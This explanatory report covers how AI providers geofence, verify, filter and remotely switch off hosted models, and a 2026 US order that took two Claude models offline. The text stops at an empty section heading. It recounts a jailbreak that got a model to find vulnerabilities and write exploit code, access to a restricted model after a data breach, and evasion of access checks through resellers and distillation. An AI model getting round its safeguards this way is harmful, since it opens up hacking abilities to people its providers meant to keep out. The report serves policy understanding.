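# Restricting and switching off deployed AI models by region, user or conflict zone

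## How providers restrict or switch off a deployed model

An AI model is deployed once people outside the company that built it can use it. The provider, which develops the model and sells access to it, can refuse access to a country, firm or person, or for certain kinds of use, and can withdraw the whole model within hours. Refusals happen every day and mostly go unnoticed, as when a sign-up page rejects a phone number or a chatbot declines a question. Withdrawals are rare, but in June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic, an American company, to shut off two of its Claude models worldwide.

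ChatGPT, Claude and most other commercial models run in data centres, and a user's device does little more than send a question and display the answer. Every request therefore passes through several systems that other people control, and the operator of any one of them can refuse it.

### The path of a request

A person needs an account to use Claude and may not get one. Anthropic texts a code to the applicant's phone and rejects a number that already belongs to another account. Its terms of service limit use to a list of supported regions, and it may ban an account created anywhere else.

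A provider usually infers a user's location from the device's internet address, which databases match to a country. Allowing or refusing a service based on location is called geofencing. OpenAI also blocks users whose payment method is from an unsupported country, according to its *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories*. A laptop that has connected from an unsupported region can keep producing errors after its owner returns home. OpenAI suggests clearing the browser's stored data to fix this, so at least part of the check seems to rely on that data.

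Providers also verify the identity of some users, a check that banks call "know your customer". According to *Identity verification on Claude*, Anthropic does this only in some cases, for instance when a user wants certain capabilities. An individual shows a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Someone who signs up for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and business registration number.

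Many customers rent a model through a cloud company, which has its own checks, and never deal with the provider directly. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to Claude and many other models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *How do I enable access to Anthropic Claude models on Amazon Bedrock?*, customers fill in a form about their intended use and wait for approval. These instructions date from the Claude 3 models. One customer complained in a comment below them of waiting two weeks without an answer. Customers must apply from a supported country, and their AWS account and billing address must be in one too. Anyone who doesn't meet the location requirements may get the error "Access to Anthropic models is not allowed from unsupported countries, regions, or territories." The purchase can also fail, and AWS lists a restricted location as one of the common causes.

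Other customers reach models through an application. Cursor, a program for writing code, acts as a reseller, passing its users' requests to several providers' models through its own accounts. According to Cursor's *Regions and model availability*, a model restricted in a user's region is missing from the program, so the user may never see a refusal, and the other models still work. The user can instead enter a personal API key, the secret string that identifies a paying account to the provider, but requests may still fail because the provider can also block the region. OpenAI has started to oversee such intermediaries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that since 20 November 2026 OpenAI has reviewed outside services that connect users directly to its models, and that their operators must investigate suspected violations.

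Providers filter requests and answers mainly with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block those they judge harmful. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes running several classifiers at once, each for a particular kind of harm. When one flags a problem, Anthropic's systems can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply altogether. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a fallback for Claude Fable 5, one of the two models in the June shutdown. When the classifiers block a request, it goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic deliberately sets these classifiers to catch some requests that are probably harmless, and it conceded that the version it introduced in June 2026 flags routine coding and debugging more often.

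The model is the last check on a request, and Anthropic trains Claude to decline some requests even when the filters allow them. After Claude answers, Anthropic's staff still look for patterns across an account's history that no single request would reveal, and they can warn the user or close the account.

### Who holds the switch

The programmer in this example is using a hosted model, which runs on computers controlled by the provider or its cloud partner. The provider can switch the model off, and when a cloud company hosts it, that company can too. According to LBC, AWS disclosed during the June shutdown that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions."

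"Region" has two meanings here. A provider's supported regions are the places where its customers may be, while a cloud company's regions are the places where its computers are. According to AWS's *Regional availability*, requests to Claude Sonnet 4.6 from the Cape Town data centres run only under an option that lets AWS send them to any of its commercial regions worldwide. A customer in a permitted country may therefore get answers from a machine on another continent, but moving the computation abroad does not make a customer eligible.

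Hosting gives the provider strong control because it keeps the model weights to itself or shares them only with its cloud partner. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A customer who loses access to the hosted copy therefore has no copy to run.

A customer-run model is installed on computers that the customer controls, such as those in a bank's own server room or on a military network with no internet connection. Requests to it need not pass through the provider's checks. The provider can end the contract and stop sending updates, but the customer can keep the model running unless the provider has built in a component that needs the provider's permission to keep working.

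Nobody can switch off every copy of an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The developer can take down the download page, but that doesn't affect the copies people already have. Some of these models are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. In November 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote about running Qwen 3.8 27B on a laptop.

A provider can host a model that customers also run themselves. The Chinese company DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, and AWS offers several of them from its own data centres. AWS could remove DeepSeek V3.2 from its Bedrock service, but this would not affect a firm running its own downloaded copy.

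### What a restriction can aim at

The simplest way to restrict a model is by location. OpenAI publishes a list of the countries where it supports its API, and any country not on the list is unsupported. A subscriber who signed up in a supported country may be unable to log in after travelling to an unsupported one.

Providers can also restrict individual people, typically by closing the accounts of users who keep breaking the rules. Restricting by nationality is harder, because neither a phone number nor an internet address establishes it. The US order of June 2026 covered "any foreign national," including Anthropic's own foreign employees inside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Location and nationality can also be hard to separate in practice. Anthropic's policy is based on where people are and who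 owns a company, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) relays accounts from users who lost access after verifying themselves with a Chinese passport, and from others who kept it.

The third target of restrictions is a company's ownership. Until September 2025, a company from a country that Anthropic did not serve could get access through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) bars any organisation controlled from such a country, including any that is more than 50 per cent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based there. A Singapore firm with a Chinese parent company is therefore barred, even if all its staff and computers are in Singapore. According to EconoTimes, a clarified version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026 and also covers majority stakes held by individuals.

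Capability restrictions block a kind of use and leave the rest of the model available. For example, Anthropic's classifiers may interrupt an ordinary user who asks Claude to analyse malware, but not one who asks for a security review of code. Security professionals can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* for access with fewer blocks by proving who they are, describing their work and attesting to their own security controls. The program is an allowlist, a register of approved users with everyone else refused. Customers who buy Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft link their cloud account to Anthropic's verification portal, and the permission applies there too. Coverage is incomplete where a cloud provider lacks the necessary systems. Most customers of Amazon's Bedrock service, for example, cannot join because Bedrock does not yet support human review of automated safety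 flags.

Providers can also block a particular use only in certain places. In January 2026, after an outcry over xAI's chatbot Grok, its operators blocked all users from generating images of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in jurisdictions where such images are illegal (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*).

The bluntest option is to switch off the whole model for everyone. Anthropic ended up doing this with the two models in June 2026 because it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality on the spot, so Americans also lost access under an order about foreigners.

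### New customers, existing customers and government orders

Blocking new users does much less harm than cutting off people who already rely on a service. In February 2025, DeepSeek's apps became unavailable in the South Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores while the company worked with the country's privacy regulator, according to Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). People who had already installed the app kept it. One market analysis had put the number of smartphone users at about 1.2 million in a single week of January. The regulator could only advise existing users to delete the app or keep personal information out of it.

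Remote disablement means switching off, from a distance, something a customer already uses. It is a different matter because the customer may have built software or working habits around the model. It comes in degrees. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a cybersecurity permission. It can also put an entire organisation on hold over unusual activity, and the members can ask for a review. Banned users can still log in to delete their accounts and, within limits, export their data.

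Restrictions also differ in who decides on them. Anthropic adopted its 2025 ownership rule on its own initiative, without needing government approval. It argued that governments such as China's can compel firms to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these firms could use Claude's answers to train rival models. The June 2026 directive was a legally binding order, which Anthropic obeyed while disputing the reasons for it. A provider can reverse its own decision at any time, but it has to wait for the government to lift an order.

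Many restrictions fall between a provider's free choice and a government order. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*, the US government "asked" OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first, under a nominally voluntary review in which officials would approve access customer by customer. xAI made its own decision to change Grok, but investigations were open in California and Britain at the time. Governments can also act without the provider. Indonesia and Malaysia each blocked Grok outright a few days before xAI announced its new limits.

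### Who should decide

There are four main views on who should hold this power. One is that the provider should decide, since it knows the model best and sees how people misuse it. A second is that the provider's home government should decide, since it is responsible for national security and has intelligence that companies lack. A third is that customers, especially armies and public services, should never depend on a model that someone else can switch off. The fourth is that restrictions and shutdowns should happen only through a legal process with rules known in advance and independent review.

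The same organisation can hold more than one of these positions. In 2025, Anthropic chose its own customers on national security grounds. In its statement on the June order, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." Its dealings with the US military help to explain why a customer might want a model that no outsider can switch off. *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government responded by putting the company on a supply chain blacklist.

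Much of the dispute depends on questions of fact. One is whether a restriction can affect only the people and uses it is meant for. If providers cannot tell foreigners from citizens, a government that wants to exclude foreigners may have to exclude everyone or no one. Another is whether anyone can remotely switch off a model running on someone else's computers. If not, customers who fear being cut off can run models on their own computers, but a government that wants to stop a dangerous model has a serious problem. It also matters how easily people evade the checks, through false locations, resellers or copies trained on a model's answers, and whether a restriction that can be evaded still slows people down enough to be worth having. Satellite operators and cloud companies have already cut off customers, some of them in wartime, and their record is the closest evidence of what happens when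 a private company can cut off a service. The main legal question is whether US export rules, which cover goods and technology sent to foreign places or people, apply when a foreigner uses a model whose weights never leave an American data centre.

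## The view that the provider should decide

AI providers already choose their customers, and one argument for leaving that choice with them is that they know from testing what their models can do and can watch how each account uses them. In mid-2026 OpenAI suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. (An API is the channel through which other companies' software sends requests to a model.) OpenAI suspected distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities. According to The Next Web's *The Singapore side door*, it also reported the activity to the US government. Officials would have struggled to spot the activity themselves because the evidence was in OpenAI's traffic.

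Providers can also move faster than legislators. Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies in September 2025. Ten months later, according to The Next Web, US rules blocked direct access to a handful of the most advanced models but included no general ban on Chinese-owned companies using American AI. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* normally require it to give a business customer 30 days' notice before ending the contract, but it can suspend access as soon as it "reasonably believes" that the customer is breaking its rules on use or location.

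A private company is generally free to turn customers away, within the limits of discrimination and competition law. Supporters of this view can add that a provider shares responsibility for what its product does. A chemical supplier who suspects that a buyer is making a weapon doesn't need a court's permission to refuse the sale, and most people would blame the supplier for selling. But that supplier has evidence about a particular buyer, whereas Anthropic's rule excludes a whole class of companies, whether or not Anthropic has reason to suspect them individually.

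### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic announced the rule on 4 September 2025 to stop companies from China and other unsupported regions getting access through foreign subsidiaries. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* cites a Financial Times report that a growing number of these subsidiaries were in Singapore. The rule could affect groups including ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba. It took effect immediately and also applied to customers who reach Claude through a cloud company.

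Anthropic bars any company that is more than 50 per cent owned from an unsupported region, but it gave majority ownership as one example of control, not as the definition. The rule might therefore also cover a company in which a Chinese investor holds 40 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint the board. Indirect ownership counts too, but Anthropic's announcement did not say how to calculate it. If a Chinese company owns 60 per cent of a Singapore firm that owns 60 per cent of a Dutch one, the Chinese company has a majority at each step but an economic share of only 36 per cent in the Dutch firm. The announcement's emphasis on control suggests that the Dutch firm would be barred.

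Anthropic's main reason was that governments such as China's can legally force companies to cooperate, which it thought companies would find hard to resist wherever they operate and whatever their staff prefer. It also worried that Chinese-controlled companies would use Claude to build products that end up serving an adversary's military, or to compete with American and allied technology companies.

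This argument is about legal exposure, so a company can't gain access by behaving well. A Singapore games studio with a Chinese parent would have to change owners, even if it planned to use Claude only to fix bugs. That seems harsh for a company with little that an intelligence service would want, but Anthropic could reply that it can't know what happens to Claude's answers after they reach the customer.

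An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the company's ban on China-controlled firms would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). Nicholas Cook, a lawyer with 15 years' experience at international firms in China, called it the first formal, public ban of this kind by a major US AI company. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest because the companies concerned had already been choosing Chinese models.

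News of the rule seems to have spread slowly. In November 2026, Russian media reported that Anthropic was about to cut off employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule dated from the previous year. Enforcement had also been inconsistent. OODA Loop's *Anthropic moves to close loopholes that allow Chinese access to Claude* describes Chinese companies that had still been using Claude through cloud providers and overseas subsidiaries.

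### How OpenAI and Google choose

OpenAI had acted against Chinese users more than a year before Anthropic's rule, but based on their location. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in China, though developers there could still reach OpenAI's models through the API. In June 2024 OpenAI told developers in mainland China and Hong Kong that it would block API access too, and Chen reported in the South China Morning Post that the change would take effect on 9 July. GZERO Media's *OpenAI blocks access in China* notes that the company gave no specific reason. Lu's *OpenAI Pulls the Plug on China* quotes a nearly circular explanation, that OpenAI was blocking traffic from regions not on its list of supported regions.

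Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, did not follow and kept serving eligible customers in Hong Kong from data centres elsewhere, according to TMTPost's *Microsoft Continues to Offer AI Services in Hong Kong* (2024). So when two companies sell the same model, it can be unclear which one is the provider that should decide.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all leave mainland China, Russia, Belarus, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba off their lists of supported countries. US sanctions presumably explain some of these gaps, such as Iran and Cuba, but not China. The lists still differ on several other places, including the four countries below. The table combines OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* and Google's list for its Gemini API, both from mid-2026, with a November 2026 account of Anthropic's list in *美国公司禁止俄中等国公司使用Claude* (2026), published by the Russian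 state outlet Sputnik.

| Country | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | No | Yes | No |
| Myanmar | No | Yes | No |
| Venezuela | No | No | Yes |
| Yemen | No | Yes | Yes |

Three of these four countries have seen years of armed conflict. OpenAI and Google don't explain their lists country by country, so an outsider can't tell whether a country is missing because of law, risk or a lack of commercial interest. OpenAI supports Ukraine "with certain exceptions", presumably the regions under Russian occupation. People in countries missing from Google's list may still have access, because Google suggests that they try the version of the Gemini API in its cloud. Hong Kong isn't on the list, for example, but Google has confirmed that it offers AI services there.

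All three companies forbid customers to use their models from an unsupported place or to serve people there. Google (2024) already had both rules in its API terms. The companies differ in how they treat a customer's ownership. In July 2026 OpenAI and Google confirmed that they were supplying the Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The sales were legal, although the parent companies are on the Pentagon's "1260H" list of firms it accuses of links to the Chinese military.

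OpenAI explained, "We don't think nationality alone should decide access." It serves some Chinese-owned companies in countries where it can enforce safeguards and watch for misuse. It therefore judges these customers mainly by their conduct, while Anthropic judges them by who could give them orders. Both sides could cite the suspension of the Alibaba-linked users, because OpenAI's monitoring caught something, but only after the users had the answers. Google conceded that geographical limits alone don't stop sophisticated actors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *OpenAI and Google are supplying AI to Chinese groups*.

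These differences limit what any one provider can achieve. The Information reports that a Beijing start-up founder lost access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and had switched to OpenAI's equivalent by the end of the weekend. OpenAI also bars customers in China, but it did not require identity documents.

### What the UN Guiding Principles ask

Country lists matter a great deal in places at war, where losing a service can hurt innocent people. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, are the closest thing to an international standard for decisions about these lists. They are not a treaty and create no new legal obligations. John Ruggie, the political scientist who led the drafting, finished them long before ChatGPT existed, but they apply to all companies.

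Under the principles, a company should respect human rights whether or not the local government does. This supports the case for letting providers decide, because a provider can't excuse itself by saying that the state allowed the sale. The company should look for harm connected with its business, and its duties depend on how closely it is involved. A provider that adapts a model to help a militia find and attack civilians is contributing to the abuse and should stop. If the militia does this with an ordinary subscription and no special help, the abuse is probably only linked to the provider's product. The provider should use its leverage, meaning its power to change what the customer does, and try to gain more if it has too little. If that fails, it should consider ending the relationship, taking into account any harm to human rights that leaving would cause.

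The principles therefore support withdrawal in some cases and continued service in others. The more severe the abuse, the sooner the company needs to see a change before it decides whether to leave. A company that stays should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm. In *Business, human rights and conflict-affected regions* (2020), the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of experts, called for stricter checks in conflict zones. It said companies there should study the conflict, since even a well-meant decision can favour one side, and plan early for a possible exit.

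Applied to AI, this reasoning seems to favour narrow restrictions. The provider of a hosted model has far more control than most suppliers, because it can close one account or block one kind of use and leave everything else running. In Yemen, closing an armed group's account could protect people, while withdrawing the model from the whole country would also cut off nurses and journalists. A provider that could close only the group's account would have trouble justifying a countrywide withdrawal. If it can't tell the group from other users, withdrawal becomes easier to defend.

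The principles offer less support for Anthropic's ownership rule. Anthropic defends the rule mainly on grounds of American and allied security, whereas the principles are about the rights of people everywhere, including in China. They would support refusing a company that sells surveillance tools for persecuting a minority, but they give no reason to refuse a games studio because of where its parent company is based.

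### Objections to the provider's power

Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI, yet their decisions affect whole countries. Supporters of provider control can reply that a provider governs only its own product, and that people it refuses can go elsewhere, as the founder in Beijing did. This reply is strongest when good substitutes exist, because the provider then has little power over anyone, but its refusal also doesn't stop much. Without good substitutes, the refusal matters a lot, and so does the provider's lack of a mandate.

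Customers have some influence. *Claude Fable 5 curbs* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic designed limits on the model to keep out Chinese AI labs, that Western researchers objected most strongly, and that the company soon made concessions. But Anthropic wants to keep Western researchers as customers, which gives them influence that a company it has already excluded doesn't have.

Formal remedies are weak too. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic promises only "reasonable efforts" to give written notice of a suspension and excludes liability for any resulting losses. A business in Nairobi that disputes its suspension must first try to settle informally and then go to arbitration in San Francisco. The arbitrator is independent but must apply a contract that Anthropic wrote.

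Another objection is that commercial interest shapes these choices. Anthropic bars all its customers, including American ones, from training competing models on Claude, so it would have a business reason to stop distillation even if China posed no security risk. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three rivals have begun sharing information to detect such copying. If they also shared a blacklist, a customer that one of them refused could no longer switch to another.

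In Anthropic's defence, the ownership rule cost it sales, and The Decoder reports that the company's executive expected competitors to pick some of them up. Anthropic has also turned down uses that the US military wanted, at considerable cost to itself. But it could give up some revenue now and still want to hold back future rivals. Commercial interest can also make a provider too lenient. TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a history of Claude account bans, reports from Anthropic's share prospectus that 5 to 7 per cent of the company's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its policies or terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.65 billion and $2.31 billion. These customers were not all Chinese, and Anthropic did eventually identify them, but earning this much from rule-breakers gives a company a reason to be slow to act against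 them.

Ownership rules can also penalise people for what their government does. Anthropic can answer that its rule applies to organisations, so a Chinese engineer at a German company in Berlin may use Claude. But an engineer of any nationality at a Chinese-owned company there may not, at least for work, even though neither engineer has any say over Chinese intelligence law.

Some users believe they lost their accounts because of their passports. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) describes complaints from Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, who lost their accounts after identity checks. Anthropic has not confirmed that nationality was the cause. EconoTimes reports that another user passed a review on 31 October 2026 but lost the account after a second one on 12 November. As of 12 November, Anthropic had not published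 how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed, so outsiders could not tell whether the closures were the result of a policy or a series of mistakes.

Governments also harm people who have done nothing wrong, for example through sanctions. But people can often challenge a government's decision in court. Alibaba has asked a US court to remove it from the Pentagon's list, calling its inclusion "arbitrary and capricious". Alibaba has no obvious equivalent way to challenge Anthropic's refusal to sell to it.

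## The view that the provider's home government should decide

An arms manufacturer needs an export licence to sell missiles to a foreign army. An export licence is government permission to send a controlled item or technology to a foreign place or person. People who want governments to control access to advanced AI think that a model capable of breaking into banks or power stations belongs in the same category as missiles, because a misjudgement could harm far more people than the provider's customers. Loveless, an export lawyer, notes in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology as well as physical goods.

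Officials may also know things about a customer that the provider doesn't. Anthropic's Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. In April 2026 the company offered the first of them only to selected organisations, under a scheme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers got similar tools. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the US government approved a list of 111 organisations and that Anthropic later added about 50 more. Officials suspected one of the additions, a South Korean telecoms company, of ties to China, and Anthropic quickly cut it off when they asked. Press reports identified the company as SK Telecom, which denied any link. Anthropic apparently hadn't suspected the company, and outsiders can't tell whether the officials were right.

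The provider's financial interest is another reason not to leave the decision to it. By June 2026 investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and the company had filed to go public, so withdrawing its best model would have been expensive. Its staff could honestly believe that the model was safe and still be wrong. Controls on Mythos had also failed in April, when outsiders used information from a data breach to reach the restricted model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

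### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went on general sale with safeguards to stop the public from using the model's hacking capabilities. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to Glasswing partners. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the launch several times and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

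The trouble started when researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud partners, found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon notified Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, though Herrera and Nolan report that he stressed that he was also concerned about other companies' models. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

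On Friday the administration tried to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable. An official told Axios that the conversations went on for hours. A source at Anthropic instead described a call at 1 p.m. Washington time in which the company was given 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was minor and left the models up.

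At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before providing either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national, wherever they were. This covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, because US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. He used an "is informed" letter, which immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company without public rulemaking. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports an export control expert's statement that the Commerce Department had never before used the power it cited, which comes from a 2018 law on emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that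 the law allowed this.

By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had taken both models offline for everyone because it couldn't sort its users by nationality. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. *The Once And Future Fable #3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal account of a call that evening in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "This means we can't have the model out," and Lutnick answered, "That's the point." If the account is accurate, Lutnick used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans at home, whom export controls don't normally restrict.

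The government went from Jassy's warning to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. Providers may act faster than legislators, but an official who already has the necessary power can act as quickly as a provider by signing a letter.

### Rival accounts of the danger

Lutnick's stated reason was an "unacceptable risk" that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He seems to have offered no evidence for this risk. Anthropic complained that his letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the jailbreak to it only verbally.

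David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, gave a fuller explanation on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found a jailbreak in the guardrails separating Fable from the hacking abilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, Amodei refused, and the government then "reluctantly" imposed the controls. Sacks found it absurd that a company that had wanted Mythos regulated as a cyberweapon would call a way to unlock it "not serious". He denied that the controls were connected to the administration's earlier quarrels with Anthropic.

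Another explanation involves China more directly. According to Tom's Hardware, the news outlet Semafor reported that the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. Semafor's claim rests on an anonymous source, and it may be a garbled version of the earlier dispute over the Korean telecoms company.

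Anthropic argued in its defence that the jailbreak gave people nothing they couldn't already get. Its first statement described the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, and reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same work. After two more weeks of testing, Anthropic said that its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all find the vulnerabilities that Fable had found for Amazon. It also said that all eight of the other models it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one demonstration of an attack.

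These results are hard to reconcile with Lutnick's reason for acting. A Chinese intelligence officer who wanted the abilities described in Amazon's report could have used a Chinese model. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the outcome, but it named the models, so Amazon or the government could check the results.

The best outside evidence comes from Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she calls the behaviour ordinary defensive work and argues that nobody could remove it without making the model worse at repairing software. Moussouris sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and helped create the Pentagon's first scheme for rewarding people who report security flaws. According to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*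 (2026), the administration responded by describing her as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't address her technical argument.

The government has a better argument than the one Sacks made. If somebody gets past a safeguard, it doesn't matter much that they did only harmless things, because the next person might do worse. Thezvi considers this argument and proposes testing whether the jailbreak lets someone use Fable to exploit a flaw in real software that Mythos can exploit and weaker models can't. Anthropic's published comparison doesn't quite settle the matter, because it used Amazon's examples, which turned out to be easy. Anthropic concluded that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the comparison alone can't support a claim that broad.

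The accounts of Friday are easier to reconcile. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable before they issued the order, and Anthropic didn't. One source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order "would have never happened" if Anthropic had paused access instead of dismissing the problem. Thezvi thought the government's technical case was nonsense, but still thought Anthropic should have taken Fable down while it argued. That seems reasonable when a pause of a few days does little harm and the government might know something the company doesn't. But if a company obeys every unexplained request, officials in practice make the decision without having to show that they know anything.

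In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) makes such assessments. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have tested both Fable's original safeguards and the improved ones and consider both extraordinarily strong. Their view makes the missing evidence harder to excuse, but it doesn't prove that Lutnick ignored his own experts, because they may have reached it after 12 June.

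### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June, but talks had stalled by Tuesday. Lutnick first eased the controls on Friday 26 June, when he let more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies, use Mythos 5 again, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. The controls on Fable stayed in place.

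Mythos came back before Fable, although it was the more dangerous version. It had a short list of known users, whereas anyone could subscribe to Fable. A government can inspect an allowlist, and Lutnick kept the right to change this one "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks and deal with them, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. It had also trained a new classifier to block the technique described in Amazon's report.

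Anthropic described its commitments in more detail:

- It will give government evaluators early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power for government testing.
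- It will work with the government and other companies on a shared but voluntary security standard.

Some of this continued earlier work. Anthropic had cooperated with the government on testing for nearly two years, and had worked with officials and others to test Fable's safeguards before launch. The new promises would give officials better information before the next release, which is probably the most useful result of the episode. The government should have raised any doubts about Fable before people started using it.

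Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's jailbreak would presumably score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things, but perhaps high on the last, because the request was simple. A government using such a scale could still order a shutdown, but it would have to say which of these dangers it was responding to.

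None of the commitments prevents another letter. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the settlement a fragile truce and notes that the government's apparent ability to turn off Anthropic's models could worry investors in a share sale.

### What the shutdown cost

Customers lost access to Fable for about two and a half weeks. They could still use Claude Opus 4.8 and Anthropic's other models. Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses could have come to depend on it. A shutdown six months after launch would have done far more damage.

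The loss was more serious for people defending computer networks. Some companies were using Mythos to find flaws in their own software when they lost access, and attackers would keep looking for those flaws. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's security chief, organized an open letter asking the administration to reverse its decision. More than 80 security experts had signed by Sunday and nearly 150 by Tuesday. Stamos told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research". That proved too pessimistic, since both models returned, though Fable had a stricter classifier.

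The order made no exception for allies. It covered even Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable's safeguards before release. Britain lobbied for an exemption, but The Next Web reports that a source close to Trump told the Telegraph there was "zero chance" of one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reports that officials suggested any relaxation would more likely apply to the whole world than to particular allies.

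The European Union negotiated access to Mythos 5 for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in early June, shortly before the shutdown, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. ENISA only began testing the model in September, when Anthropic already had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, that ENISA couldn't use (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). The June order was probably not the only cause of this delay, because the restrictions had ended more than two months before testing began.

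Stamos told The Verge that companies were signing backup contracts with non-US suppliers and installing open-weight models as a hedge. If enough of them do this, the US government will have fewer foreign customers to cut off, and so less influence over who uses advanced AI.

### The limits on GPT-5.6

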